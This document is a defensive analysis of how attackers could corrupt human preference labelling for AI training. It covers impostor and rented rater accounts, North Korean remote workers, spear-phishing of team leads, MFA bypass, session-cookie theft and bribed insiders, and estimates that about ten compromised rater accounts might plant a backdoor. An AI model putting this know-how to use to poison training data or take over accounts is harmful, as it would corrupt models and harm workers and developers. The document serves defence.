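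Raters who copy the same chatbot repeat its mistakes, which don't cancel out as careless raters' varied mistakes tend to. If 100 raters in the example programme all relied on one chatbot, 20,000 labels, or 10% of the total, would share its biases, such as favouring long answers. Asking several raters to judge each comparison would help less than usual, because some of them might be using the same chatbot. Raters who use a chatbot may also be pasting a client's confidential prompts and unreleased answers into another company's product.

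### How wage fraud helps an attacker

People who cheat for wages want to spend as little effort as possible on each task. They have no reason to favour a particular wrong answer, which limits the harm they do. Random clicking can't plant a secret trigger. In the rice comparison, honest raters chose refrigeration 88% of the time. If 43% of the accounts clicked at random, refrigeration would still win 72% of the time, and no amount of random clicking could make it lose. But if the same 43% always chose the stove, each answer would win about half the time.

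A competent impostor who only wants the wages may do no harm to the labels. Victor told Tudor that accounts survive if the work is good and are suspended if it is poor. Quality checks therefore tend to remove lazy impostors and keep skilled ones. A careful attacker would be among the skilled ones, answering honestly on everything except the subject they are targeting.

The fraud still helps an attacker in three ways. It supplies verified accounts, along with proxies and brokers. It also provides cover, because a vendor used to spam may close a suspicious account without checking whether its labels were slanted in one direction. Finally, the brokers already manage teams. A broker with 40 accounts in the example programme would control 8,000 labels, compared with 5,000 for a real team lead's group. An attacker could pay the broker to give workers slanted instructions, as a corrupted team lead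 might.

Brokers might not agree, because they could lose their income if a vendor noticed a slant. But they don't seem particularly scrupulous. A member of the same WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish supermarket chain.

### What an organised state effort can do

North Korea (DPRK) sends small teams of trained software developers abroad to get remote jobs under other people's names, mainly to earn money despite sanctions. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates the income at $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024.

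In the method the report describes, an accomplice appears on camera for the job interview, and then the real worker blames a technical fault and moves the conversation to phone or text. Once hired, the worker has the company's laptop sent to a "laptop farm", a house in the country where the worker claims to live, and controls it from abroad. An accomplice at the house keeps dozens of these laptops running. Some of these workers have stolen data or cryptocurrency, or installed hidden access for later use.

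*North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that over 320 companies had hired North Korean IT workers within a year. CrowdStrike also thought it very likely that some applicants used AI to change their faces on live video calls, which would let one person interview several times for the same job. One accomplice, Christina Chapman, kept 90 laptops at her home in Arizona. She helped the workers use the stolen identities of nearly 70 Americans to get 309 jobs, which paid $17.1 million in total, or about $55,000 each.

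These figures show that ordinary hiring checks can fail hundreds of times, even at large companies. The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many applications the companies rejected. Labelling jobs should be easier for impostors to get in some ways. Many raters use their own computers, so an impostor doesn't have to redirect a company laptop, and an employer filling a thousand places quickly has little time to check each applicant.

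Neither CSIS nor Gerut describes a case at an AI labelling company. Low pay may be part of the reason. A defector said that each worker must earn $10,000 a month, and a group of European Outlier workers interviewed by researchers averaged about €1,200, so a North Korean worker would need roughly seven such accounts. Specialist work pays far better and might be worth pursuing. The lack of described cases is weak evidence that none have happened. CSIS points out that companies have strong reasons to hide that they hired a North Korean worker, since they could lose customers and face legal liability, and a vendor that closes a false account may never learn who was using it. Outlier's guidelines exclude people in North Korea, but that rule can't stop someone who lies about their location.

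### What each check can and can't stop

No platform has published how often its checks catch an impostor, so the table below relies on the methods account traders and North Korean workers have used, and on reasoning about the gaps.

| Check | Whom it stops | How to get past it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document at sign-up | People using invented names | Borrow a real person's document | Several names share a phone number or payment account |
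| Live face check at sign-up | People with a stolen document | The owner passes, then hands over the account | A later check finds a different face |
| Device and location signals | VPN users, and people running many accounts on one computer | Residential proxies and separate devices | Working hours or language settings don't fit the country |
| Repeated face checks | Buyers who can't reach the original owner | Rent from an owner who stays available | A rater passes only after long delays |
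| Screen or camera recording | Substitutes at the keyboard, and raters with a chatbot on screen | Use a second device | Long idle periods, then finished answers |
| Skill tests | Unqualified people and random clickers | A skilled substitute takes the test | Paid work is much worse than the test |

The deadline matters a great deal for repeated checks. The *Account Verification Guidelines*, a help page for annotators, give people 30 days to respond to an invitation and seven days to finish after starting. That gives someone using another person's account plenty of time to contact the owner. If the check opened without warning at the start of a session and closed after a few minutes, it would be much harder to pass for someone on a different continent from the owner.

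The same help page describes verification as a way to ensure that only the account holder can withdraw money. This should deter people who want wages, but an attacker who wants to slant labels can leave the money in the account.

Suppose, using invented rates, that someone other than the owner works on 30 of the example programme's 1,000 accounts. A surprise face check catches 80% of these impostors and wrongly fails 1% of honest raters. The first round catches 24 impostors and fails about ten honest raters. After three rounds, probably no impostor is left, but about 29 honest raters have failed at least once. Now suppose that half of the 30 accounts have an owner who is always ready to scan their face. Those 15 impostors pass every check. About 29 honest raters still fail at least once in three rounds, so more checks of the same kind would mostly annoy honest raters.

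A vendor should then look for links between accounts, such as shared devices, shared payment details, or proxies that connect at the same times. It can see these links even when the account's real owner passes the face check.

Skill tests are worth running mainly for the quality of the work. Some vendors now also interview applicants, and TELUS Digital may record AI-assisted interviews for certain labelling positions. A recording gives the vendor something to compare with later work, but applicants can get their answers from AI, as CrowdStrike found with the North Koreans.

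The example programme's 40 team leads and ten safety reviewers should face stricter checks than the raters, and there are few enough of them to make this affordable. CSIS reports that after an attempted infiltration in 2024, one cybersecurity company began verifying identities by fingerprint and releasing laptops only to people who showed photo identification when they collected them. Amir Landau of the security firm CyberArk suggested to Gerut that employers find a referee's contact details independently instead of using those the applicant supplies. He also recommends giving people access only to what they need, and only for a limited time, to reduce the damage an impostor could do.

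### What the checks cost workers

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) calls the identity checks invasive and says workers must accept them to earn money. The complaints went to regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). They also cover tracking software and Scale AI's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data. No regulator has ruled on them.

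The complaints against Scale AI describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, found that the data could be turned into a video of a whole work session. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that, according to one complaint, a Dutch worker's computer was connecting to LinkedIn and Google trackers, among others.

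Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires consent. It said the tools prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and keep payments accurate. However, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice about screen monitoring on some Outlier projects, in which Scale AI says that its legal basis under the GDPR is "legitimate interests" rather than consent. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects.

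Scale AI's monitoring takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include private messages or other tabs. The company normally deletes the screenshots after seven days. It can suspend an account or withhold pay based on an automatic detection, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* goes further, allowing the company to record a contractor's full screen and to use the camera during tasks to check their face, eye movements and presence.

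The people who bear these burdens have little power to refuse them. The Italian magazine IrpiMedia, in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), summarises DiPLab's interviews with 35 European Outlier workers. Their average pay was about 30% below the local cost of living. They were not paid for time spent waiting for tasks, and their pay was halved if they overran a limit of around 20 minutes. These terms give workers a reason to use a chatbot or rent out an account, so better pay and more realistic time limits might prevent some of the fraud that the monitoring is meant to catch.

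The privacy objection is strongest against advertising trackers, which a vendor could remove without making impersonation easier. Trackers may also weaken security by revealing to outside companies which tasks a person is working on. Face checks are easier to justify, because without them a vendor has little chance of noticing that an account has changed hands. But they require the vendor to store face images and identity documents that a thief would want, and Scale AI's policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last activity. A vendor could reduce the risk by keeping only what it needs for the next face check.

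Honest raters who fail a check should also be able to reach a person quickly and keep the pay they have earned. Vendors should explain each check and always run it in the same place inside the platform, so workers can recognise a fake request.

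## Estimating how many staff would be phished, and what lowers the number

An attacker who can't get hired and doesn't want to buy an account from a broker can try to steal one from an honest worker. The usual method is spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one recipient. In the largest field test, about one in ten people clicked the link in a spear-phishing message written by an AI. At that rate, an attacker who wrote to all 40 team leads in the example programme could be almost certain of at least one click. Training staff to spot these messages only slightly lowers the number who are phished. Changing how they log in helps much more, because it can make a stolen password useless.

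### How many people click

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran that test on 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. For each employee with information online, their program searched the web for their email address, turned the first five results into a short profile, chose a plausible sender such as a conference organiser, and wrote a message. Each message took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.03. A senior researcher also personalised 100 messages by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic messages.

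| Message | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

The two generic messages together had a click rate of 3.9%, so AI personalisation seems to have multiplied the rate by more than two and a half. The real effect is probably smaller, because most of the generic messages went to employees with no public information, who seem to click less in general. Among employees who did have public information, the generic messages had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, in groups of about 100 people each. Personalisation therefore probably came closer to doubling the rate. The 24.2% is also uncertain. It comes from 24 people out of 99, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

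Having little information online didn't protect people. Employees with short or medium profiles clicked on about 12% of the AI's personalised messages, compared with about 6% for those with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI wrote vaguer messages when it had more material. Raters rarely appear on a staff page, but an attacker can use other sources. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that as few as ten public Instagram posts gave a language model enough material to personalise a message.

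Details about a target's work seem to help phishers most when they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers fake AI-written messages that used increasing amounts of information about their jobs. Each extra level, from the employer's name up to a colleague and a shared project, raised by 28% the odds that a worker would choose to open the link. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the messages were fake, so the survey measured what they said they would do. An outsider would struggle to learn a rater's colleagues and projects, but a breach at a vendor, like the one at Mercor, could expose them.

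*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller experiment with much higher click rates. It divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing message, 54% for messages written by human experts, 54% for messages written by AI, and 56% for AI messages that a person could correct.

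The two studies tested very different people. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers around universities with a $5 gift card, asked for their university and field, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The emails then offered these students and researchers a chance to work on a research project. Volunteers who expect a relevant email are more likely to open one than employees at work. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the 54% is just 13 or 14 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 72%. TU Braunschweig had warned all its employees a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rate there. Staff given no warning would probably click more than 10% of the time, but well under 54%.

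The 54% figure is cited more widely than its evidence supports. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results in a journal article published in June 2026, so a recent citation doesn't mean new data. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives 54% and 12% as industry figures for real phishing operations, but they match the experiment's results exactly and probably come from the same 101 volunteers.

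For planning, 10% is a reasonable central estimate and 24% is a sensible pessimistic one. Czybik and colleagues used small open models of at most 14 billion parameters, and today's attackers have much better ones. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, a stronger commercial model already matched human experts in 2024. An attacker may now get close to the human rate for a few cents per message.

### The chance that somebody clicks

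An attacker who needs only one account cares about the chance that anyone clicks. If each person clicks with probability p, each ignores the message with probability 1 − p. If people decide independently, the chance that all n of them ignore it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one click is therefore

P(at least one click) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the ten safety reviewers at a 10% click rate, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

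| Click rate | 10 safety reviewers | 40 team leads | 1,000 raters: expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (generic) | 33% | 80% | 39 |
| 10% (personalised by AI) | 65% | 98.5% | 100 |
| 24.2% (personalised by a person) | 94% | over 99.9% | 242 |

Even a generic message would probably catch at least one team lead. Cutting the click rate from 10% to 3.9% still leaves an 80% chance of at least one click among 40 people. Making each team lead somewhat more careful is therefore not enough to protect the group.

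The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to click, which isn't true. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at an American university. Staff who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. If the average click rate in a group stays at 10%, such differences slightly raise the chance of at least one click. For example, if two of the ten reviewers have a 30% chance of clicking and the other eight have 5%, that chance is 67% instead of 65%.

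The quality of the message matters more. People who receive the same message tend to click or ignore it together. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to write a poor message that 2% of people click or a good one that 18% click. The average is still 10%, but the chance of catching at least one of the ten reviewers falls to 52%. However, an attacker whose first message fails can send another the next month.

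### From a click to a usable account

A click doesn't usually give the attacker an account. The person still has to type a password into the fake page, and the password has to work.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails and did something dangerous, such as typing a password or enabling a harmful feature in an attachment, on 4.14%, so 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. This share is probably too high for links, because three of the eight emails carried attachments, and for those the company could record only the dangerous action, so it counted each one as a click too. Nobody checked whether the passwords were real.

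Hydari and colleagues' data suggest a much lower share. Staff clicked on 12.47% of all messages, and 2.99% typed in login details in the campaigns that asked for them. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 24%, although the two rates cover different sets of campaigns. The share for a given message is probably between 24% and 73%, depending on how convincing the fake page is.

If the account needs only a password, the attacker now has access. Many organisations also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second step, such as entering a code sent to the person's phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts whose passwords had leaked in 2022. Attackers had tried the stolen password on 7,861 accounts that had a second step, and that step stopped 98.6% of these attacks.

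That figure is too optimistic for spear phishing. It is based on attackers who had leaked passwords, many of whom probably had no contact with the account's owner. Someone running a fake login page can ask the victim for the code as well. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of personal accounts, in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing attacks, but only 76% of targeted ones. If 24% of targeted attacks still succeed, a second login step leaves a serious risk for the people attackers most want to reach.

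The next table combines these rates for one personalised message sent to everyone in a group. The assumptions are that 10% of the group click, and that 24% to 73% of those who click type a real password.

| Outcome | 10 safety reviewers: chance of at least one | 40 team leads: chance of at least one | 1,000 raters: expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 65% | 98.5% | 100 |
| Password typed | 22–53% | 62–95% | 24–73 |
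| Account opened, if the second step stops 76% of attacks | 6–16% | 21–51% | 6–18 |
| Account opened, if it stops 98.6% | 1% or less | 1–4% | 1 or fewer |

Multiplying rates from different organisations gives only a rough estimate, but it shows that adding a good second step where there is none cuts the risk far more than any plausible change in the click rate.

The last column also matters for poisoning, because about ten rater accounts might be enough to plant a backdoor. Sending 1,000 personalised messages would cost about $30, much less than buying ten accounts. If the rating platform asked only for a password, those messages could yield between 24 and 73 accounts, all belonging to raters already working on the right project. But the attacker needs the raters' email addresses and must get past the platform's device and location checks. The owners are also still using their accounts and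 may notice work they didn't do.

### What anti-phishing training achieves

Many organisations respond to phishing by training their staff. Most commonly, the organisation sends staff fake phishing messages, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report the best test of this method. UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, ran the trial on 19,789 full-time employees in 2023. The hospital assigned employees at random to five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent each person one fake message a month for eight months. There were ten different messages, and the groups received them in varying orders. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, they saw one of these training pages:

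| Training page | General advice | Advice about the message the person clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Text to read | Group 2 | Group 4 |
| Questions to answer | Group 3 | Group 5 |

Click rates depended heavily on the message. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. The rates were 27.7% for a message about a new dress code and 18.6% for one about a traffic ticket. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven messages. If everyone had been equally likely to click, the figure would have been about 64%, which is another sign that some people click more than others.

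Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, from about 13.8% to 12.0% across the ten messages. After adjusting for the message, the month and each person's earlier mistakes, they estimated that trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If training took the same 1.7 points off the 10% rate in the example programme, the chance of phishing at least one safety reviewer would fall from 65% to 58%, and the chance of phishing at least one team lead would fall from 98.5% to 97%.

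The hospital also required all employees to take a security course once a year. People who had just finished it clicked about as often as people who had taken it many months earlier.

Part of the explanation is that employees mostly ignored the training. They closed more than half of the training pages within ten seconds and completed only 24% of them. Those who completed a page with questions had 19% lower odds of clicking later than others in the same groups who had not. Interactive training may work when people complete it, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. For plain-text pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. People saw these pages repeatedly only if they kept clicking, so the higher odds may reflect who those people were more than any effect of the text.

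Other trials have found both harm and benefit. In Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's study, employees who saw an optional training page after a mistake went on to click more. The half of the workforce assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the people who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

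The same research group then tested which part of training helps. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake phishing messages to 4,554 employees over about six weeks. Some who typed in login details saw a training page. Others received only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. Among employees who made at least one mistake, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three messages, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the email. With groups of this size, the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing message made no measurable difference.

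Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly as a reminder that phishing exists. This fits the hospital's results, since people who close a page after a few seconds can still notice that they have been caught. Their conclusion also suggests that a short reminder works as well as a long course and takes much less time. The threat in the email is harder to recommend, because a contractor who could lose a project over a mistake has a good reason to hide it, and the vendor needs to hear about mistakes quickly.

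If a vendor does show a page after a mistake, the page should ask people to report suspicious messages. In Hydari and colleagues' data, when the page had urged people to report, those who had clicked once were no longer much more likely to click again. The university didn't assign these pages at random, so this is weaker evidence than the trials.

### Warnings and reports from staff

A warning on the message had a much larger effect than training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun added a banner to some of the fake emails saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees without the banner clicked 3,964 times, while a similar number of employees with a short banner clicked 1,427 times, almost two-thirds fewer. A longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion did no better.

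Real warnings would probably help less. The company put banners on all the fake messages in those groups, but a mail filter must first detect that a message is suspicious. When Czybik and colleagues tested TU Braunschweig's commercial filter on their messages, it flagged one out of 3,949. Putting a banner on every message from outside the organisation would avoid this problem, but people who see it all day may stop reading it.

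Language models may make better filters. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it identified 97% of the 363 phishing messages and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that flagged one legitimate message in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. A vendor should try such a filter on several thousand of its own emails before relying on it.

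Employees can also warn each other. The company in Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's study gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on a fake message arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month study, and they reported more when told they had been right. A second automatic filter dealt with most of the reports, leaving the security staff with about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

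The at-least-one formula also applies to reports, where it helps the defender because one good report can be enough to block a fake site. Employees who used a single specialised program for repetitive work reported 7.6% of the fake messages. At that rate, a message sent to all 1,000 raters would produce about 76 reports, with around eight in the first five minutes. If an attacker wrote only to the ten safety reviewers, the chance of at least one report would be 55% at that rate, or 92% at the 22% rate found among general office workers.

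Reports come too late to protect the first victims, since an attacker can use a stolen password within seconds. Most victims also don't report the attack. Among employees who had done something dangerous and received no training page, only 6% reported the message immediately afterwards. A vendor should make it easy for people to report their own mistakes, promise not to punish them, and pay raters for the time they spend reporting.

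### Text codes, app prompts and hardware keys

Meyer and colleagues compared the three most common second steps, using the same accounts with leaked passwords:

| Second step | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | The person types a code sent to their phone | 1.66% |
| App code | The person types a code shown by an app | 0.99% |
| App prompt | The person taps "approve" in an app | 0.97% |

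An app therefore let through about 40% fewer attacks than text messages did. All of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes the app they tested, but their finding that text messages are weaker agrees with the earlier Google study. Any of the three is far better than a password alone. Across all Microsoft business accounts, attackers took over an estimated 1.0% of those without a second step during the study, compared with 0.008% of those with one. Some of that difference may be because organisations that require a second step are also more careful in other ways.

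All three methods have the same weakness against a live phishing page. Suppose a team lead follows a link to a copy of the rating platform's login page and types in a password. The attacker's program passes the password to the real platform, which sends the team lead a code. The team lead types the code into the fake page, and the program passes that on too. An app prompt fails in a similar way. The team lead thinks they are logging in, so they expect the prompt and tap "approve". In both cases, the attacker is then logged in as the team lead.

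Hardware keys and passkeys prevent this without relying on the person to spot a fake site. A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or is held against a phone, and it stores a separate secret for each website. When someone logs in, the website sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the key uses its secret to sign both. The real website accepts the signature only if the address is its own, so a fake site at a slightly different address can't get a signature that works on the real one. The victim also has no code to read out or type. A passkey works the same way, but the person's phone or computer stores the secret.

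Security specialists call these methods phishing-resistant. They address the step where 24% of targeted attacks got through in the example programme's table of outcomes. Some people would still click, and some might still type an old password into a fake page, but the attacker couldn't use it to log in.

The 50 people whose accounts matter most, the team leads and safety reviewers, should have hardware keys. Each needs two in case one gets lost. At an assumed price of $50 per key, the total is $5,000, probably less than an hour's training for all 1,000 raters would cost. The raters could use passkeys on the phones and computers they already own.

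### What still gets past a good login

An attacker who can't log in can try to steal a session from someone who already has. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) lists stolen sessions, along with phishing, among the ways past multi-factor authentication. After someone logs in, the website stores a small file called a session cookie in their browser so that they don't have to log in again for every page. Harmful software on the computer can copy this file. The attacker then loads it into another browser and appears to be already logged in, so the website doesn't ask for the key.

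Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works. The platform can also tie the session to one device, so that a copied cookie fails elsewhere. It should ask for the key again before the most dangerous actions, which in the example programme would include editing the rating instructions, changing a gold question and approving a release. Asking raters to touch a key for each of 200 labels would be a nuisance, but a team lead might change a gold question only a few times a week.

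An attacker can also get around a hardware key by persuading the help desk to reset the login. The attacker phones, claims to be a team lead who has lost their phone, and asks the staff to register a new one. The $100 million breach at the casino company MGM, which Heiding and colleagues cite as an example of deceiving people, reportedly began with a call like this.

The help desk should therefore never register a new device during the call that requests it. It can call back on a number on file, ask the person's manager to confirm through a separate channel, and send a notice to the person's old devices, then wait a few hours before registering the new one. For a small group like the safety reviewers, someone who knows the person can check their identity on a video call. This is unreliable as the only check, because faked video is now good enough to fool people, as the North Korean job applicants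 have shown.

A vendor can also undo this protection by keeping a weaker method as a backup. If the login page offers to text a code to anyone who has forgotten their key, the fake page can ask for that code instead. The backup should be the second hardware key. If a rater's passkeys sync between devices through an Apple or Google account, that account also needs a strong login, because an attacker who takes it over might get the passkeys.

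### Contractors on their own devices

Nearly all the figures above describe employees whose organisation controlled their email. UC San Diego Health sent its messages to full-time staff with hospital accounts and left temporary workers out of the analysis. The company in Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's study could add banners and a reporting button because it ran the mail program. A vendor can't do this for raters who use their own Gmail accounts and computers, and can't see messages they get on WhatsApp or Facebook.

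Raters might click more often than these employees. In Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's study, the most vulnerable employees were those who used one specialised program all day for repetitive tasks, which describes labelling well. They clicked more than employees who rarely used a computer. The hospital's most successful messages were about working conditions, which change constantly for raters. A message saying "Your project has paused. Verify your account within an hour to keep your place" would look normal to someone like Katya, whose real job offer gave her 45 minutes' notice.

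There are also reasons to expect fewer clicks. Raters check text for mistakes all day, and many know how well AI can write. Some have already come across the scams that surround the account trade. None of the phishing studies described here tested labelling contractors, so a vendor should treat 10% as a starting point and prepare for a higher number.

The vendor could measure the rate itself if its workers agreed to occasional tests. If 100 of 1,000 raters clicked on a test message, the true rate for that message would probably lie between 8% and 12%. The estimate for team leads would be much less precise, because there are fewer of them. Four clicks out of 40 would be consistent with anything from 3% to 24%, and it is safer to assume that one of them will eventually click. The result also depends heavily on the message, as the hospital's range of 1.8% to 30.8% shows, so a manager could create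 the appearance of progress by making the next message easier to spot. To find out whether training works, the vendor has to send the same messages to trained and untrained staff and compare the results.

The defences that transfer best are the ones the vendor can build into its own platform. It can require a passkey from every rater, whatever email service or device they use. It can also put all project offers and payment notices inside the platform, alongside the identity checks, and tell raters that it will never send a login link by email or chat. Raters can apply that simple rule however well a message is written. The rule fails if managers break it whenever a project is urgent, so the vendor has to enforce it on its own recruiters first.

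Harmful software is harder to deal with because a rater's family may share the computer and the vendor has little right to inspect it, as the dispute over Scale AI's monitoring shows. For ordinary raters, it is more practical to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen session, for example by ending sessions after each shift and capping labels per hour. An attacker can do much more damage with the access of a team lead or safety reviewer, so the vendor should give these staff computers that it manages and block access to the instructions, gold questions and release controls from any other device.

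## Estimating and reducing the risk of bribed or coerced insiders

A team lead with a hardware key and a managed computer is hard to phish, but an attacker can still offer them a bribe. In the best-documented parallel, criminals bribed customer support agents for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2024 and 2025. Many of the agents worked through outside companies. Like most raters, they earned modest pay from a vendor while handling a wealthy client's confidential data. The case is useful for understanding how a bribery scheme works, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people accept bribes.

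### The Coinbase and TaskUs case

TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017, some of them at a centre in Indore, India. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. The bribers seem to have been a loose network of young English speakers known as "the Comm". They wanted customers' personal details so that their partners could pose as Coinbase staff and talk those customers into handing over cryptocurrency.

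The price comes from a lawsuit that Coinbase customers brought against TaskUs. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes the complaint, which alleges that one employee in Indore began stealing data in September 2024. It also alleges that she and others received $200 for each photo of a customer's account, and that she took 200 photos on some days. At that rate, one photo would have earned about a third of a month's wages, and a day of 200 photos would have earned $40,000, or between five and seven years' wages.

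Those earnings look too high. The employee's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers. At one photo per customer, the bribers would have paid $2 million, yet the complaint alleges bribes totaling $500,000 or more, according to CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K*. Perhaps the bribers paid for only some of the photos. Even at a tenth of the alleged price, the employee would have earned a day's wages from each photo, for a few seconds of work.

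The scheme in Indore was discovered in January 2025, when someone caught the employee photographing her work screen with her own phone, former TaskUs employees told Reuters in a story carried by Claims Journal (2025). Three of them said the company told Coinbase immediately. Coinbase told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that its routine monitoring had detected the improper access. Both accounts may be right, since the bribers also recruited people at other outsourcing companies. Coinbase says it recognised the incidents as one campaign only after it received a ransom demand on 11 May, about four months after the discovery in Indore.

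The companies have admitted much less than the customers allege:

| Point | What the companies say | What the lawsuit alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the thefts | December 2024 | September 2024 |
| TaskUs staff involved | Two people | A network that included team leaders and operations managers |
| Payment | Cash offers, no amount given | $200 a photo |
| Social Security numbers | Last four digits only | Social Security numbers, with no such limit |
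| Layoffs in Indore | TaskUs confirms that it laid off 226 staff | TaskUs could not identify everyone involved |

The claim about managers relies on one former employee, and TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit". Customers' lawyers made the allegations, although Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* (2025) calls them prosecutors. TaskUs has in turn alleged, without giving details, that Coinbase's own employees took part. Police in India arrested a former support agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). The customers' suits against Coinbase were still in pretrial proceedings in February 2026, according to an order in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *In re* (2026).

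The damage was large compared with the bribes. Coinbase said in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that the thieves copied data on less than 1% of its monthly transacting users, which came to more than 69,000 people. It expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and reimbursement.

### How buying a label differs from buying a record

Bribed labeling is harder to notice than data theft, because stolen records eventually turn up somewhere. After the Coinbase theft, impostors called customers and the thieves demanded $20 million. When a bribed rater marks the worse of two answers as better, no data is stolen and customers have nothing to report. The attacker also has no reason to reveal the attack by demanding a ransom, because it works only while the developer keeps using the labels.

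A bribed rater also shows none of the usual signs of theft. Coinbase could look for agents who opened customer records without a business need, but a bribed rater opens only the comparisons that the platform assigns, and works at a normal speed during normal hours.

In two respects, though, labels are easier to protect than customer data. First, a slanted label stays in the database with the rater's account attached, so an investigator can compare it with the rater's other work months later. Photographing a screen leaves nothing in the company's systems. Second, a briber can't easily tell whether the rater slanted the labels or just took the money, whereas a photo of a customer's account proves that the insider delivered. Secret ballots make votes hard to buy for the same reason. The rater could send the briber a picture of each click, but that takes time and creates evidence against both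 of them.

A briber can easily check whether a bribed team lead has edited an instruction. All raters see the edit, so the briber can confirm it through any rater account, perhaps a rented one.

### Other documented bribe offers

Four other cases give an idea of what attackers offer for better access:

| Target | Offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter manager, about 2014–15 | At least $300,000 and a $20,000 watch | Accepted; later convicted |
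| Tesla employee, 2020 | $500,000 or $1 million | Reported it; the FBI stopped the plot |
| BBC reporter, 2025 | A share of the ransom, with about $55,000 guaranteed | Reported it; no breach |
| CrowdStrike employee, 2025 | $25,000 | Shared screenshots; dismissed |

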